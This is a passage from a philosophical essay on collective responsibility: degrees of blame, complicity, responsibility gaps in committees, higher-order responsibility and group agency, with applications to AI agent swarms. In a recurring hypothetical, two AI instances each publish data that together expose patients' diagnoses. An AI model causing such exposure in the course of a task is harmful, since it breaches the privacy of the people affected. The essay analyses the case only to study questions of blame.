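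An agent's degree of responsibility can depend on how one describes the case, which gives an investigator some room to reach a preferred answer. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. A model that records only who threw gives each of them 1/2. A model that also records whose rock hit the bottle gives Billy 0. Suzy's degree is then 1 if the model allows for the possibility that Billy throws and misses, and 1/2 if it excludes that possibility because he never misses.

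The result is different for safeguards. Suppose three inspectors each examine a part, any one of them could reject it, and all three miss a crack. The harm would not have happened if any one of them had noticed it, so *k* = 0 for each, and all three have a degree of 1. Adding people lowers the degree when several acts were each enough to cause the harm, but not when several people could each have prevented it. If a proper check by any one of the firms at Grenfell would have kept the cladding off the tower, then each firm's failure made a difference.

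The degree of responsibility assumes that we know all the facts. Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of blame*, which depends on what a person could know when they acted. It is the average of their degrees of responsibility in the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. If each thought all ten rifles were equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

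A director who votes for the dangerous product without knowing how the others will vote is in a similar position. If the director thinks there is a 20% chance of a 6–5 result and an 80% chance of 11–0, the degree of blame is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/6, or one third.

Blame can be calculated from what someone believed or from what they should have believed. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a doctor gives a patient a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. If the doctor had no idea of the danger, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could reply that the danger was well documented and the doctor should have checked, which would make the degree of blame high.

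The same question arises for the two AI instances that together exposed patients' diagnoses. The exposure required both publications, so each instance has a degree of responsibility of 1. Neither knew about the other's file, which suggests a degree of blame near 0. But lists of residents are common, and an instance that publishes medical records with dates of birth and postcodes arguably should have expected someone to have one. The instance that published the list of residents has a better excuse. These judgments about blame assume that an AI instance can be blamed at all.

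### Taking part in a joint project

All the tests so far start from what one person's act caused. The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks this is the wrong place to start. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which about 1,000 aircraft with 8,000 crew took part and the firestorm killed about 25,000 civilians. Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* notes that 999 bombers would have killed just as many people as 1,000. Yet according to Hormio's *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology* (2017), the men's own sense of accountability rested on what they had done together rather than on the difference each had made.

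Kutz distinguishes what makes a person accountable from what the person is accountable *for*, which philosophers tend to confuse. He agrees that the first must be a fact about that person, but the second can be something other people did. If I tell my little brother to hit you, I am accountable because of what I said, and the blow is part of what I am accountable for.

Kutz bases an individual's responsibility in a joint project on a *participatory intention*, the intention to do one's part in something a group is doing. If you buy the cheese for a picnic and I buy the wine, each of us intends to contribute to the picnic, though neither of us makes it alone. Under his Complicity Principle, if I intentionally take part in a wrong that a group commits, I am accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make".

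The NESS test arguably already counts each bomber crew at Dresden as a cause of the firestorm. Presumably some smaller number of bombers would have been just enough to start it, and each aircraft belongs to a set of that size. Kutz replies, as Hormio explains it, that solving the causal puzzle doesn't solve the moral one. Even if we could trace the flames from each bomb, removing one aircraft would leave the raid as terrible as before. This seems right to me as far as it goes. The NESS test shows that each crew contributed, but it doesn't explain why they should answer for the whole firestorm rather than only for their own few bombs.

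It is less clear what a crewman is to blame for. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert distinguishes two readings of Kutz. On the strong reading, a survivor may blame any crewman for destroying Dresden, which is hard to accept because no single crewman destroyed it. On the weak reading, the survivor may blame him only for taking part, which Gilbert thinks is too obvious to need a theory. Hormio prefers the weak reading but denies that it is obvious, since people often excuse themselves by saying their part was small.

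Kutz allows for degrees of accountability. He imagines a manufacturer whose control modules go into both consumer goods and land mines. An engineer who designs the modules suspects this but does not know it. Kutz holds the engineer accountable to the victims of the mines, though less so than the vice president who sells the mines. The engineer is more accountable than the clerk who ships both mines and blenders, because design takes thought and skill.

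The engineer might answer, "I only design modules." Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, argues that Kutz has no adequate reply. Kutz says that such a narrow description is psychologically unsustainable given what the person actually does all day, but some people deceive themselves well enough to sustain it easily. Pauer-Studer would look instead at the rules and aims that make up the person's role. A basketball player may break a rule now and then but cannot reject the rules altogether and still be a basketball player. In the same way, someone whose job depends on an organisation's principles can't coherently claim to have nothing to do with them, even if they believe the claim.

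A joint project can also cause harm that nobody in it intended. Kutz thinks the participants are still accountable, but often in a way much weaker than blame. If I let the cat out and a wasp gets in and stings you, I am not at fault and you shouldn't resent me, but I ought to be sorry and to help. He applies the same idea to groups. Everyone working on the Herald of Free Enterprise intentionally took part in running a ferry service, so on this view they all owed some acknowledgement of the deaths, including a steward who had nothing to do with the doors.

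The principle is harder to justify where there is no joint project. Kutz (2010), in *Problematic Accountability*, calls pollution by many separate people an "unstructured collective harm" and concedes that the usual basis for his principle "does not obtain". Each person's pollution may also do too little harm for anyone to perceive, which is a further difficulty for causal tests. In Levine's example, nearly all drivers on the Washington Beltway speed, which causes at least one death a day. They have no common aim, and a single driver who slowed down would make the road slightly more dangerous.

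Kutz falls back on what he calls a quasi-participatory basis for responsibility. Gun sellers who ignore the violence that follows from their trade have no joint plan, but they share suppliers, lobbyists and an attitude to what they sell. Polluters share a way of life that depends on common infrastructure, and their victims can identify them as a group. Kutz adds that people may have symbolic reasons to stay out of a harm they can't prevent, because taking part suggests they wouldn't care even if they could prevent it.

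These considerations give people a reason to examine their own conduct, but they are a much weaker basis for blame. Others have tried to strengthen that basis. Lawson (2013) holds that people are to blame for collective harms if they knowingly participate, whether or not they contribute causally. This may cover a driver who knows what speeding does, but the view needs to explain what the driver is participating in. *Whose Fault Is It?* (2023) takes nearly the opposite approach and broadens the idea of causal contribution.

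AI instances working for different clients look more like the Beltway drivers than the Dresden crews. They may come from the same developer and run on the same model, as gun sellers may share a supplier, but neither instance in the medical example was taking part in what the other was doing. If the developer had put them on one team with one assignment, the case for applying Kutz's principle would be much stronger.

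### What individual faults leave over

The individualist approach identifies more responsible people than are apparent at first, but Thompson concedes that the harm can still exceed all their faults put together. Senior people may be more culpable than those who directly caused the harm, but their individual errors also look small beside it. The Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010 killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, and no one's mistake on the rig or in the boardroom seems as great as that harm.

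It can still make sense to blame individuals. Thompson (2014) says in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that people can be responsible for specific and substantial mistakes without being responsible for the whole disaster.

Chockler and Halpern's two measures suggest one reason for the mismatch. Suppose five people each have a safety check to make, and each independently skips it one time in ten. A disaster happens only if all five skip their checks. When it does happen, each person has a degree of responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have prevented it. But someone who skips a check can expect it to matter only if the other four skip theirs too, a 1 in 10,000 chance. Each person's degree of blame is therefore 0.0001. Adding all five together gives only 0.0005, and even that is generous because these numbers are not really shares.

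The total rises quickly if people know how careless their colleagues are. If each of the five expects each of the others to skip the check half the time, each has a degree of blame of 1/16, for a total of about 0.31. The total reaches 1 when they expect the others to skip about two checks in three. So the mismatch is greatest among people who are occasionally careless and have good reason to trust each other, and it can vanish in an organisation where everyone knows that hardly anybody checks.

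## Whether an outcome can leave no one responsible

A group of slightly careless people can cause a harm far greater than the blame they deserve. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, counts any such mismatch as a responsibility gap, even when several people are partly to blame. Most of the formal literature is about the narrower question of whether a group can cause a harm for which none of its members is responsible at all. The best-known argument that it can is about a committee of three.

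### A decision that every member opposed

Philip Pettit imagines an employee-owned firm where a committee of three employees must decide whether everyone will take a pay cut to fund a safety device. The members vote on whether the danger is serious, whether the device would work and whether the loss of pay is bearable, but not on the pay cut itself. The pay cut goes ahead if and only if each question gets a majority of yes votes.

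| Member | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Pay cut justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three members think the pay cut is unjustified, because each thinks a different condition fails. But each condition still passes by two votes to one, so the pay cut goes ahead. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. Legal theorists have described the same pattern in a three-member jury that decides a case point by point.

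Suppose the spouses of the worse-off workers complain that the pay cut is unfair. Pettit thinks they can blame only the committee as a whole. The argument is roughly this:

1. The pay cut wronged these families, and someone should answer for it.
2. Every member judged that the pay cut was unjustified, and voted as they judged.
3. No member was in a position to see what the procedure was likely to do with their votes.
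4. People who opposed an outcome, and could not see that their votes would help to bring it about, are not responsible for it.
5. So no member is responsible, and only the group is left to blame.

This is a clearer case than the Herald of Free Enterprise, because nobody on the committee was careless. Pettit also thinks such gaps would matter in practice, because people would have an incentive to organize so that a committee does what they want and none of them is held responsible.

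The third premise may be true of people using an unfamiliar procedure for the first time, but a committee that has met for years will probably have noticed that it sometimes approves things nobody wants. The main replies to Pettit assume that the members understand the rules, so they don't show that Pettit is wrong about members who don't.

### Voting no on everything

Braham and van Hees hold someone responsible for an outcome if that person's conduct was one of its causes, by the NESS test, and the person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to be a cause. All three members meet the first condition, because the pay cut could not have passed without all three ballots. Whether they meet the second depends on what else they could have done.

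Take A, who voted yes, yes and no. Suppose A thought that each of the others was equally likely to vote yes or no on each question. A's ballot then had a 1 in 8 chance of being one of the causes of a pay cut. Both of the others would have to find the loss bearable (a 1 in 4 chance). They would also have to split on the danger, the device or both, so that A's yes was needed, without both voting no on either (a 1 in 2 chance). If A had voted no on all three questions, the chance would have been zero, because a no vote can never help a pay cut pass. The same is true of B and C, so all three could have made sure they didn't contribute, and on this test all three are responsible.

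To escape responsibility, the members would have had to misreport what they believed. A thinks that the danger is serious and that the device works, and could escape only by voting that neither is true. Braham and van Hees accept that if such voting is unacceptable, no member had a better alternative and Pettit's conclusion follows. They object that Pettit never settles whether it is unacceptable. They are reluctant to approve of misreporting by experts whose job is to judge facts, but see little wrong with it when people vote on values or interests. Voters in ordinary elections, for example, often abandon a favourite candidate who cannot win.

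Pettit's committee is hard to classify because two of its questions, whether the danger is serious and whether the device works, are factual, while the third, whether the loss of pay is bearable, is largely about values. Suppose members may vote tactically on the pay question but must be honest about the facts. B and C could then have switched their votes on pay to no, which would have cut their chance of contributing from 1 in 8 to 1 in 32. A had already voted no on pay, so A had nothing left to change. On this compromise B and C are responsible and A is not, so there is no responsibility gap.

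The philosopher Frank Hindriks has a reply that does not require anyone to lie. If the pay cut was wrong by the committee's own criteria, at least one of the three majorities was mistaken, so at least two members voted for something false. Hindriks thinks we can hold people to account for such errors, since voting for the truth is always acceptable. This works well against members who ignored the evidence, but it seems unfair to those whose evidence was good yet misleading. Braham and van Hees themselves accept that false but justified beliefs can produce a responsibility gap, though they think this happens only under peculiar conditions.

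Their test also has a harsh consequence for honest people with mixed views. Rejecting the device could be harmful too, if a worker later gets hurt, and the only ballot that does everything possible to avoid a rejection is yes to all three questions. A's honest ballot is mixed, so A has not done everything possible to avoid either result and is responsible whichever way the committee decides. This is tolerable if "responsible" means only that A must answer for the decision and can take some credit if it was right, but much less so if it means that A deserves blame for giving an honest opinion.

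### Which procedures leave gaps

The pay-cut committee uses only one procedure, and its rules may make the individualist's position unusually easy to defend. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte 2021) studies all procedures of the same general kind, in which members vote yes or no on several criteria, a threshold such as a majority determines the group's answer to each, and those answers determine the decision. It assumes that members know the rules, may vote untruthfully, and have no idea how the others will vote.

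The last assumption means that members cannot calculate chances, so the test compares ballots case by case. One ballot is better than another for avoiding a decision if it avoids that decision in every case where the other would, and in at least one more. Members are responsible for a decision if they could have cast a better ballot for avoiding it. A gap occurs when the group makes a decision although no member could have cast a better ballot for avoiding it.

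By this test, the pay-cut committee never has a responsibility gap. Voting no on everything is a better way to avoid the pay cut than casting any other ballot. The pay cut can pass only if at least two members vote yes on something, so at least two members are always responsible for it.

Duijf and Van De Putte prove that the same holds for every *monotonic* procedure, meaning one in which a yes on a given criterion can push the decision in only one direction. In such a procedure, every member knows which answer on each criterion works against the decision. If all members give those answers, so does the group, and it does not make the decision. So if the group does make the decision, at least one member must have given an answer that helped it.

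The proof fails if the effect of a yes answer depends on the answers to other questions. In the main counterexample, a government asks three experts whether to adopt a farm policy. The experts vote on whether the policy would create serious inequalities among farmers, whether it would produce a surplus of food, and whether society needs a surplus. The government will adopt the policy if the answer to the first question is no and the answers to the other two match, because the policy would then supply a surplus that society needs or avoid one that it doesn't.

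Suppose all three experts vote no on inequality, yes on a surplus and no on the need for one. The government rejects the policy, which is a terrible mistake because food then runs short. Could any expert have cast a better ballot for avoiding the rejection? A yes on inequality always counts against the policy, so the only alternatives to consider are the three other combinations of answers on surplus and need. The table compares them with the ballot the expert cast, in two situations that could have arisen. In both, the other two experts also vote no on inequality.

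| Other two experts' answers on surplus and need | Yes, no (the ballot cast) | No, no | Yes, yes | No, yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One votes yes, yes; the other votes no, yes | Adopt | Reject | Adopt | Reject |
| One votes no, no; the other votes no, yes | Adopt | Adopt | Reject | Reject |

Each alternative ballot leads to a rejection in at least one situation where the ballot cast would have avoided it. So no other ballot was better, and none of the three experts is responsible for the rejection. This responsibility gap arises only when the policy is rejected. If the government had adopted the policy, at least one expert would have been responsible, because voting yes on inequality is always a way of opposing the policy.

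The gap is strange, though. All three experts thought the policy should fail and voted accordingly, and it failed. They escape responsibility only because they supposedly had no idea how the others would vote. If each had thought the other two equally likely to say yes or no to each question, each expert's ballot would have given the policy a 72% chance of rejection, and voting no on both surplus and need would have reduced this to 53%. Under Braham and van Hees's probabilistic test, all three would then be responsible. Duijf and Van De Putte have shown that gaps are logically possible even when people may vote as they like, but this example doesn't show that real committees often have them.

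A more realistic case is a hiring committee that can postpone its decision. It invites candidates who meet all three criteria, rejects those who meet none, and discusses the rest later. No member can be sure of voting against "discuss later", because an extra yes might turn a rejection into a postponement or a postponement into an invitation. By Duijf and Van De Putte's test, no ballot is better than any other for avoiding a postponement, so no member is ever responsible for one. A panel that sorted safety problems into "fix", "ignore" and "review again" in the same way could keep putting off a repair without any member being responsible.

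Duijf and Van De Putte also show that if a simple-majority procedure rules out gaps, so that at least one member is always responsible for a decision, it also ensures that a majority of the members are responsible.

### Responsible for different things

Even when a procedure leaves someone responsible, it may be unclear what they are responsible for. Braham and van Hees describe an economics department that must choose between Ben, Alice and Charlie. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory, and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, and the chair breaks it in favour of Ben.

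A committee member who voted for Alice helped create the tie, and so helped Ben win. That member is responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, because a vote for Charlie would have made that less likely. But the member is not responsible for the hiring of a man, since a vote for Alice was the best way to avoid it. Someone who voted for Charlie is instead responsible for the hiring of a man but not of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the outcome. Braham and van Hees call this *fragmentation*.

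A procedure leaves a gap when nobody is responsible for some feature of the outcome. It fragments responsibility when the people who are responsible for anything are not all responsible for exactly the same features. A theorem shows that any procedure with at least three possible outcomes that never does either must have a dictator, a person who can force any outcome whatever the others do. Without a dictator, such a procedure can avoid gaps only by sometimes fragmenting responsibility.

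The reasoning is roughly as follows. A member who does everything possible to get Charlie hired is not responsible for Charlie's rejection. If responsible people must all be responsible for the same things, that member cannot be responsible for anything else about the outcome either. So when people push for different candidates, only those who got what they wanted can be responsible. If someone must be responsible for every outcome, at least one person must get what they wanted each time. Braham and van Hees show that this can hold in every case only if one particular person can always get their way.

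Their example of a gap is simpler. Two friends have agreed to meet but forgot to say where, and each must go to either Grand Central Station or Café Central. The two places are equally likely, so each friend has a 50% chance of missing the other wherever they go. They pick different places. Each is responsible for their own choice of place, but neither is responsible for their failure to meet, because neither had an option with a better chance of meeting. One can close the gap by tracing responsibility back to when they forgot to settle the place, but this doesn't work for people who never had a chance to talk.

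Braham and van Hees point out that some failures to coordinate are serious, unlike a missed coffee, and cite an argument that one among sharecroppers in India is a source of poverty. They had earlier argued that gaps are too rare in committees to matter much, but they now concede that this argument is not very convincing outside committees. The theorem shows only that some combination of choices would lead to a gap or to fragmentation. People might never make those choices, so the theorem doesn't establish how common the problem is.

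Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation. This seems sensible, and disaster inquiries already accept it. On the Herald, one person could be responsible for the open doors and another for the missing warning lights. But fragmentation makes it hard to compare people's responsibility. If two committee members are responsible for different features of a bad appointment, someone has to judge which feature was worse before deciding who deserves more blame, and both members will dispute the answer.

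Fragmentation can also make people responsible for results they hate. In the 2000 US presidential election, George W. Bush won Florida and New Hampshire, although Al Gore and Ralph Nader together had more votes in each state. Nader's supporters were mostly much closer politically to Gore than to Bush. They were responsible for Bush's victory because they could have made it less likely by voting for Gore. If they had done so, they would instead have been responsible for Nader's defeat.

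### Preventing the harm whatever the others do

Much recent work in computer science uses a stricter test. An agent bears *counterfactual responsibility* for a harm if they had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. Braham and van Hees require only that the agent could have made their own contribution less likely. A member of the pay-cut committee could make their contribution less likely by voting no on everything, but could not guarantee that the pay cut would fail, because the other two could vote yes on everything. So under the stricter test no member is responsible, and Pettit's gap returns even if the members may vote untruthfully.

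*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) explains the test with two factories, A and B, beside a river. It takes 15 kg of a pollutant to kill the fish. The next table applies both tests to cases in which the fish die, assuming each factory could reasonably have kept its waste out of the river.

| Stocks of pollutant | What happens | Counterfactually responsible | Responsible on Braham and van Hees's test |
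|---|---|---|---|
| A has 20 kg, B has 10 kg | Both dump | A | A |
| 10 kg each | Both dump | A and B | A and B |
| 20 kg each, deciding at the same time | Both dump | Nobody | A and B |
| 20 kg each, deciding at the same time | Only A dumps | Nobody | A |
| 20 kg each, A decides first | A does not dump, then B does | B | B |
| 20 kg each, A decides first | A dumps, then B does not | Nobody | A |

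When the factories have 10 kg each, either can save the fish by holding back, so both are counterfactually responsible if the fish die. The two AI instances that together exposed patients' diagnoses are counterfactually responsible in the same way, although neither knew about the other. The definition does not require knowledge, so it is at most one part of a theory of blame.

The two tests give different results when each factory has 20 kg and they decide at the same time. Neither can guarantee that the fish will live, because the other might dump. So nobody is counterfactually responsible, even if A alone poisons the river. This is hard to accept as an account of blame, because A did the poisoning, and the fact that B could have done the same is a poor excuse.

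The strict test makes more sense for someone designing rules in advance. If there is always an agent who could have prevented the harm without anyone's help, the designer knows that one careful agent in the right place is enough to prevent it. This is the idea behind a gap-free law, a set of bans under which at least one agent is responsible for every forbidden outcome.

The order of moves matters because an agent who acts later may know more. Suppose B decides after A and can see what A did. If A held back, B knows that the fish will live unless B dumps, so if B does dump, B is counterfactually responsible for killing them. This narrows the responsibility gap but doesn't close it, because B can't save the fish once A has dumped. Jiang and Naumov compare this to "give way" signs, which determine who decides first at a junction and so who is responsible for a crash.

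Voting in turn would change the verdict on Pettit's committee too. Suppose A announces all three answers first, then B, then C. After A says that the loss is not bearable, B could block the pay cut by saying the same, since two votes out of three would settle the question. If B doesn't, C can still block it by voting no on the device or on the loss. So if everyone votes as in Pettit's example, B and C are counterfactually responsible and A is not. B and C would still have had to misreport their beliefs to stop the pay cut, but they could no longer say they had no way of knowing what their votes would do.

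### Responsibility for the gap itself

The remaining gap is the case where A dumps first. Jiang and Naumov close it by asking who could have prevented the gap itself. If A had held back, the fish might still have died, but then B would have been responsible. A could therefore have guaranteed that someone would be responsible for any death. Because A did not, A has what they call *second-order* responsibility.

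With three factories, each holding 20 kg and deciding in the order A, B, C, finding someone responsible may require a further order of responsibility. If A holds back and B dumps, nobody can save the fish after that, so nobody is counterfactually responsible. B is second-order responsible for this gap, because B could have held back and left the outcome to C. If A dumps, neither B nor C can prevent the gap, so B is not even second-order responsible. A is then third-order responsible, for the fact that nobody is responsible for the gap.

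Jiang and Naumov give a more familiar example. If a conference committee member does not review an assigned paper, that member is responsible. If the chair never assigned the paper to anyone, the chair is second-order responsible. If the chair fell ill and nobody appointed a replacement, no one is second-order responsible either.

They prove that the process always ends. If *n* agents each act once, in a fixed order and knowing what happened before, then whenever they break a rule they could have obeyed, at least one of them is responsible at the *n*th order or lower. Sometimes fewer orders are enough. For example, if A has 20 kg and B and C have 10 kg each, someone is responsible at the second order. But checking whether a given number of orders is enough is computationally hard, and it gets harder with each additional order allowed.

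The theorem's importance depends on how much high-order responsibility matters. Second-order responsibility is a natural idea, and a chair who forgot to assign a paper deserves criticism. But with 1,000 agents, the theorem shows only that somebody is responsible at the 1,000th order or lower, and few people would recognise the higher orders as responsibility. The theorem also requires the agents to take turns. When two factories with 20 kg each decide at the same time, neither can guarantee even that someone will be responsible, so adding further orders does not help.

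The usual alternative is to hold responsible the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by acting together. Suppose that in the three-factory case A doesn't dump, but B and C do. B and C could have agreed to spare the fish, so together they are the responsible group. Jiang and Naumov object that B and C can then blame each other, and prefer to say that B is second-order responsible. Their answer gives the public a single factory to blame, but it lets C off, even though C also put 20 kg of poison into the river.

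## Whether the group itself can be responsible

Jiang and Naumov want to give the public a single factory to blame. Pettit's answer to cases like the pay-cut committee is instead that some groups are agents in their own right, and that such a group can be to blame for something even when none of its members is.

In a 2007 article, *Responsibility Incorporated*, Pettit sets three conditions for being fit to be held responsible. The agent must face a choice that matters morally. It must be able to judge the options, which takes a grasp of right and wrong and access to the relevant facts. And it must have enough control to act on that judgment. We don't blame a toddler who releases the brake on a pram, because the toddler faces a choice that matters but cannot judge it. We also don't blame a driver who has a stroke at the wheel, because even a driver who knows what ought to happen next has lost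 control of the car.

### How an organisation could qualify

A group has to be an agent before it can meet these conditions. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), the philosopher Christian List, who wrote *Group Agency* (2011) with Pettit, counts something as an agent if it represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on its surroundings to pursue them. Even a thermostat qualifies, as does a ferry company that tracks its bookings, aims to make a profit and schedules its ships accordingly.

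Anthony Quinton thought that we speak only metaphorically when we say a group believes or wants something. On his view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law just means that most workers are. List replies that social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without ascribing goals and beliefs to them, and that we normally accept something as real if our best explanations need it. A critic could answer that ascribing them is only a convenience, and that a patient enough scientist could explain everything through the members. The pay-cut committee is a harder case for Quinton because it concluded that the pay cut was justified while all three members thought it wasn't, so its conclusion can't be shorthand for theirs.

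Pettit's conditions require more than agency, because an agent as simple as a thermostat cannot tell right from wrong. List thinks an organisation can make moral judgments if it has procedures for making them and acting on them. For example, a ferry company might have a safety board that can judge whether a practice is too dangerous and whose decisions bind the managers. The company would also need the facts, but these can be spread among its staff as long as they reach the people deciding. On the Herald, the master did not know that the doors were open, but the company's managers had received the suggestion about warning lights.

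A company with no such procedures seems to escape blame by being badly organised. List would close this loophole by requiring powerful organisations in high-stakes work to show that they are fit to be held responsible before they get a licence. If the ferry company could not have shown this, it should not have been licensed to run ferries.

Control is the hardest condition for a group to meet. Whatever a company does, some employee does it, and if the employee acts freely, it is unclear what is left for the company to control. Pettit answers with the example of a sealed flask of boiling water. One molecule cracks the glass, but the boiling made it nearly certain that some molecule would. In the same way, a company that gives one officer two posts at sailing time makes it likely that someone will eventually leave the ship's doors unattended. Changing the roster would do far more to prevent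 this than replacing the officer. If another employee would have done the same thing, that is good evidence that the organisation was in control, though it is a poor excuse for the individual.

We cannot conclude that a group is responsible merely because responsibility gaps are unwelcome. List explicitly rejects the inference from "nobody else is to blame" to "the group must be". Some harms may be nobody's responsibility. A group is responsible only if it meets the conditions for responsibility.

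### Punishing the group and excusing its members

Punishing a company also punishes people, because a fine comes out of dividends, wages or fares, and many of those who pay had nothing to do with the harm. This is a common objection to holding companies responsible, but prison sentences also hurt prisoners' children, and nobody concludes that the prisoners were not responsible. Liability is also different from fault. Joel Feinberg separated the two in an essay that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* summarises. In one of his four arrangements, a whole group is liable although some of its members did nothing wrong. In another, the fault belongs to the group itself and does not pass to the members.

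The harm to innocent members is still a reason to choose the penalty carefully. List mentions restricting what a company may do instead of taking its money, though a ban on sailing would also put deckhands out of work.

A penalty on the group can also influence its decisions without anyone working out which member would be at fault. Suppose warning lights cost £5,000 and would prevent a capsize that otherwise has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the company expects a £20 million penalty for a capsize, fitting the lights avoids an average of £20,000 in penalties, so its managers have a financial reason to fit them even if they don't know which officer would have left the doors open.

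Thompson objects that blaming the organisation lets individuals hide behind it. List replies that members can also be responsible if they knowingly carried out the group's decision, authorised it, or designed the structure that produced it. On the Herald, this could include the officers, the directors and whoever decided that the master should take silence to mean the doors were closed. Blaming the company as well does not reduce anyone else's blame, because blame is not a fixed total to be divided.

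An investigator with limited time may settle with a company that is willing to pay and then stop looking for the individuals responsible. That is a reason to pursue both, as the Grenfell detectives have done.

List's reply is less convincing against someone who thinks a group's responsibility must consist entirely of its members'. After all, a group can act only if its members do. List compares the members to parts of a body, since a person's muscles and brain produce a punch but the person threw it. The comparison is imperfect because an employee, unlike a muscle, can refuse to take part and so can be blamed. List says that the punch would still be the person's even if one part of the brain were itself an agent. That seems right, but it only shows whose act the punch was, and the agent inside the brain might still be partly responsible.

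### Strangers who could have organised

Many joint harms come from people who belong to no organisation. List imagines a freak stampede in a town centre that injures several people, although the pedestrians, the police and the council all behaved properly. The crowd has no goals and cannot make judgements. List compares the case to a natural disaster, in which there is no responsibility to assign.

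The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of people can sometimes be responsible. In one of her examples, strangers in an underground carriage watch one passenger kill another, although together they could easily overpower the attacker. Held thinks they are to blame for not doing so, because it was obvious what they should do. In another example, passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building and cannot agree how to free him. Held thinks they can be to blame for failing to form a group that could decide on a method, but not for failing to use a particular one, since no method was obviously right.

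Blaming a random collection of people differs from blaming a company. In a passage that List quotes, Held says that if a random collection of three people is responsible for a failure, then each of the three is responsible. Nothing follows about any particular member when an organised group is responsible, because the group has a method of making decisions as well as a list of members. So a random collection cannot be responsible when every individual in it is innocent.

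A group that does not exist yet cannot have duties, so a duty to organise must be a duty of each person. It might require each passer-by to say that something has to be done, suggest a way of choosing, and go along with the choice. Suppose three passers-by each favour a different method of freeing the man. Each method has a 70% chance of working, but only if all three use it together. If they keep arguing, he dies. If they draw lots, he has a 70% chance, even if nobody knows which method is best. So people can be at fault for not organising even when they are not at fault for any of their opinions.

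Each passer-by might wait for someone else to start organising the group, just as Darley and Latané's students could assume that another listener had gone for help. But anyone can suggest drawing lots, so no passer-by can claim that they were unable to organise the group.

The passers-by can see the victim and talk to one another. Drivers on the Washington Beltway know that speeding kills people but cannot agree with one another to slow down while driving. At most, each could support stricter enforcement. The two AI instances that together exposed patients' diagnoses were in a worse position because neither knew there was anyone to organise with. An agent cannot act on a duty to organise if it does not know that a problem exists, who else is involved, or how to contact them. If anyone failed in a duty in that case, it was more likely someone who could have put the two instances in touch.

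### A test for collective agents

In an October interview published by Franklin and Rachman (2026) in *Q&A*, List discussed swarms, which are large groups of AI agents that work on something together. He thinks the long debate about corporations offers a template for AI because group agents were the first artificial agents. He counts the Catholic Church among the oldest that survive. But he repeats that a crowd moving through a public space is not a group agent, whatever patterns emerge in it.

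List also describes an effect that is easy to mistake for group agency, in which a group becomes much more capable than its members without becoming an agent. In the 1990s the political scientist Nicholas Miller took students' multiple-choice exams and invented an extra student, who gave whichever answer was most common in the class. This imaginary student did much better than the average real one, but it had no goals and could not have decided to cheat. A swarm of AI agents can benefit from pooling its answers in the same way. If 17 agents each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority is right about 80% of the time. If they are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

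*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a behavioural test for whether a group is an agent. A group passes if we can correctly predict what it does by treating it as a single agent pursuing a goal, even when someone changes the circumstances.

The first example is a common design for learning systems that combines a "critic" and an "actor". The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action the critic rates highest. Suppose lever A pays out 30% of the time and lever B 70%. An accurate critic rates them at 0.3 and 0.7, so the actor pulls B. If someone swaps the payouts, the critic changes its ratings and the actor switches to A. Neither part has reward as its goal, since the critic's goal is accuracy and the actor's is high ratings. But together they do exactly what a single reward-seeker would do,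 before and after the swap, so as a pair they pass the test.

Agents that share a goal may still not behave like one sensible agent. Suppose two agents must each choose plan X or plan Y. Both get 2 points if they both choose Y, 1 point if they both choose X, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would always pick Y twice. Two separate agents can get stuck on X, because an agent that switches alone lowers the score from 1 to 0. Each is then doing the best it can given the other's choice. If each instead assumes that the other will adapt, both choose Y, as a single agent would.

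How a group makes decisions can determine whether it behaves like a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their own country would pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. When the median vote decided the level, their prediction errors were 89% smaller than if they had assumed that nothing would change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, their errors were 9% larger than under that assumption. The citizens were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the decision rule.

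They also prove that a group is not an agent in any interesting sense if every member has a fixed policy, meaning one that would stay the same whatever happened to the other members or to the payoffs. (One can describe anything as an agent that is indifferent to every outcome, but that description can't be used to predict anything.) The theorem assumes that the description of the group keeps all the information its members act on.

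The test is for agency, and a group can pass it without being responsible for what it does. A school of fish dodging a predator might pass, but nobody would hold it responsible. For responsibility, Pettit also requires the ability to judge what is right.

### Three arrangements of AI agents

Suppose the two instances that exposed the diagnoses had worked for one client under a coordinating instance, which assigned the tasks and approved each publication. This team has a goal, gathers information and acts on it. It must choose whether to publish the second file, and that choice matters. The coordinator can see both files and can stop either, so the team has the necessary facts and control. It is a good candidate for a group agent fit to be held responsible, provided that AI systems can make moral judgments. List sees no conceptual reason why they could not.

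Without the approval step, each worker publishes its own file. The team still has a shared goal, but no part of it ever compares the files. List requires only reasonable access to the facts, which the team had because it could have compared the files in a few seconds. By that standard, not knowing the facts doesn't excuse it. Thompson applies a similar standard of negligence to executives.

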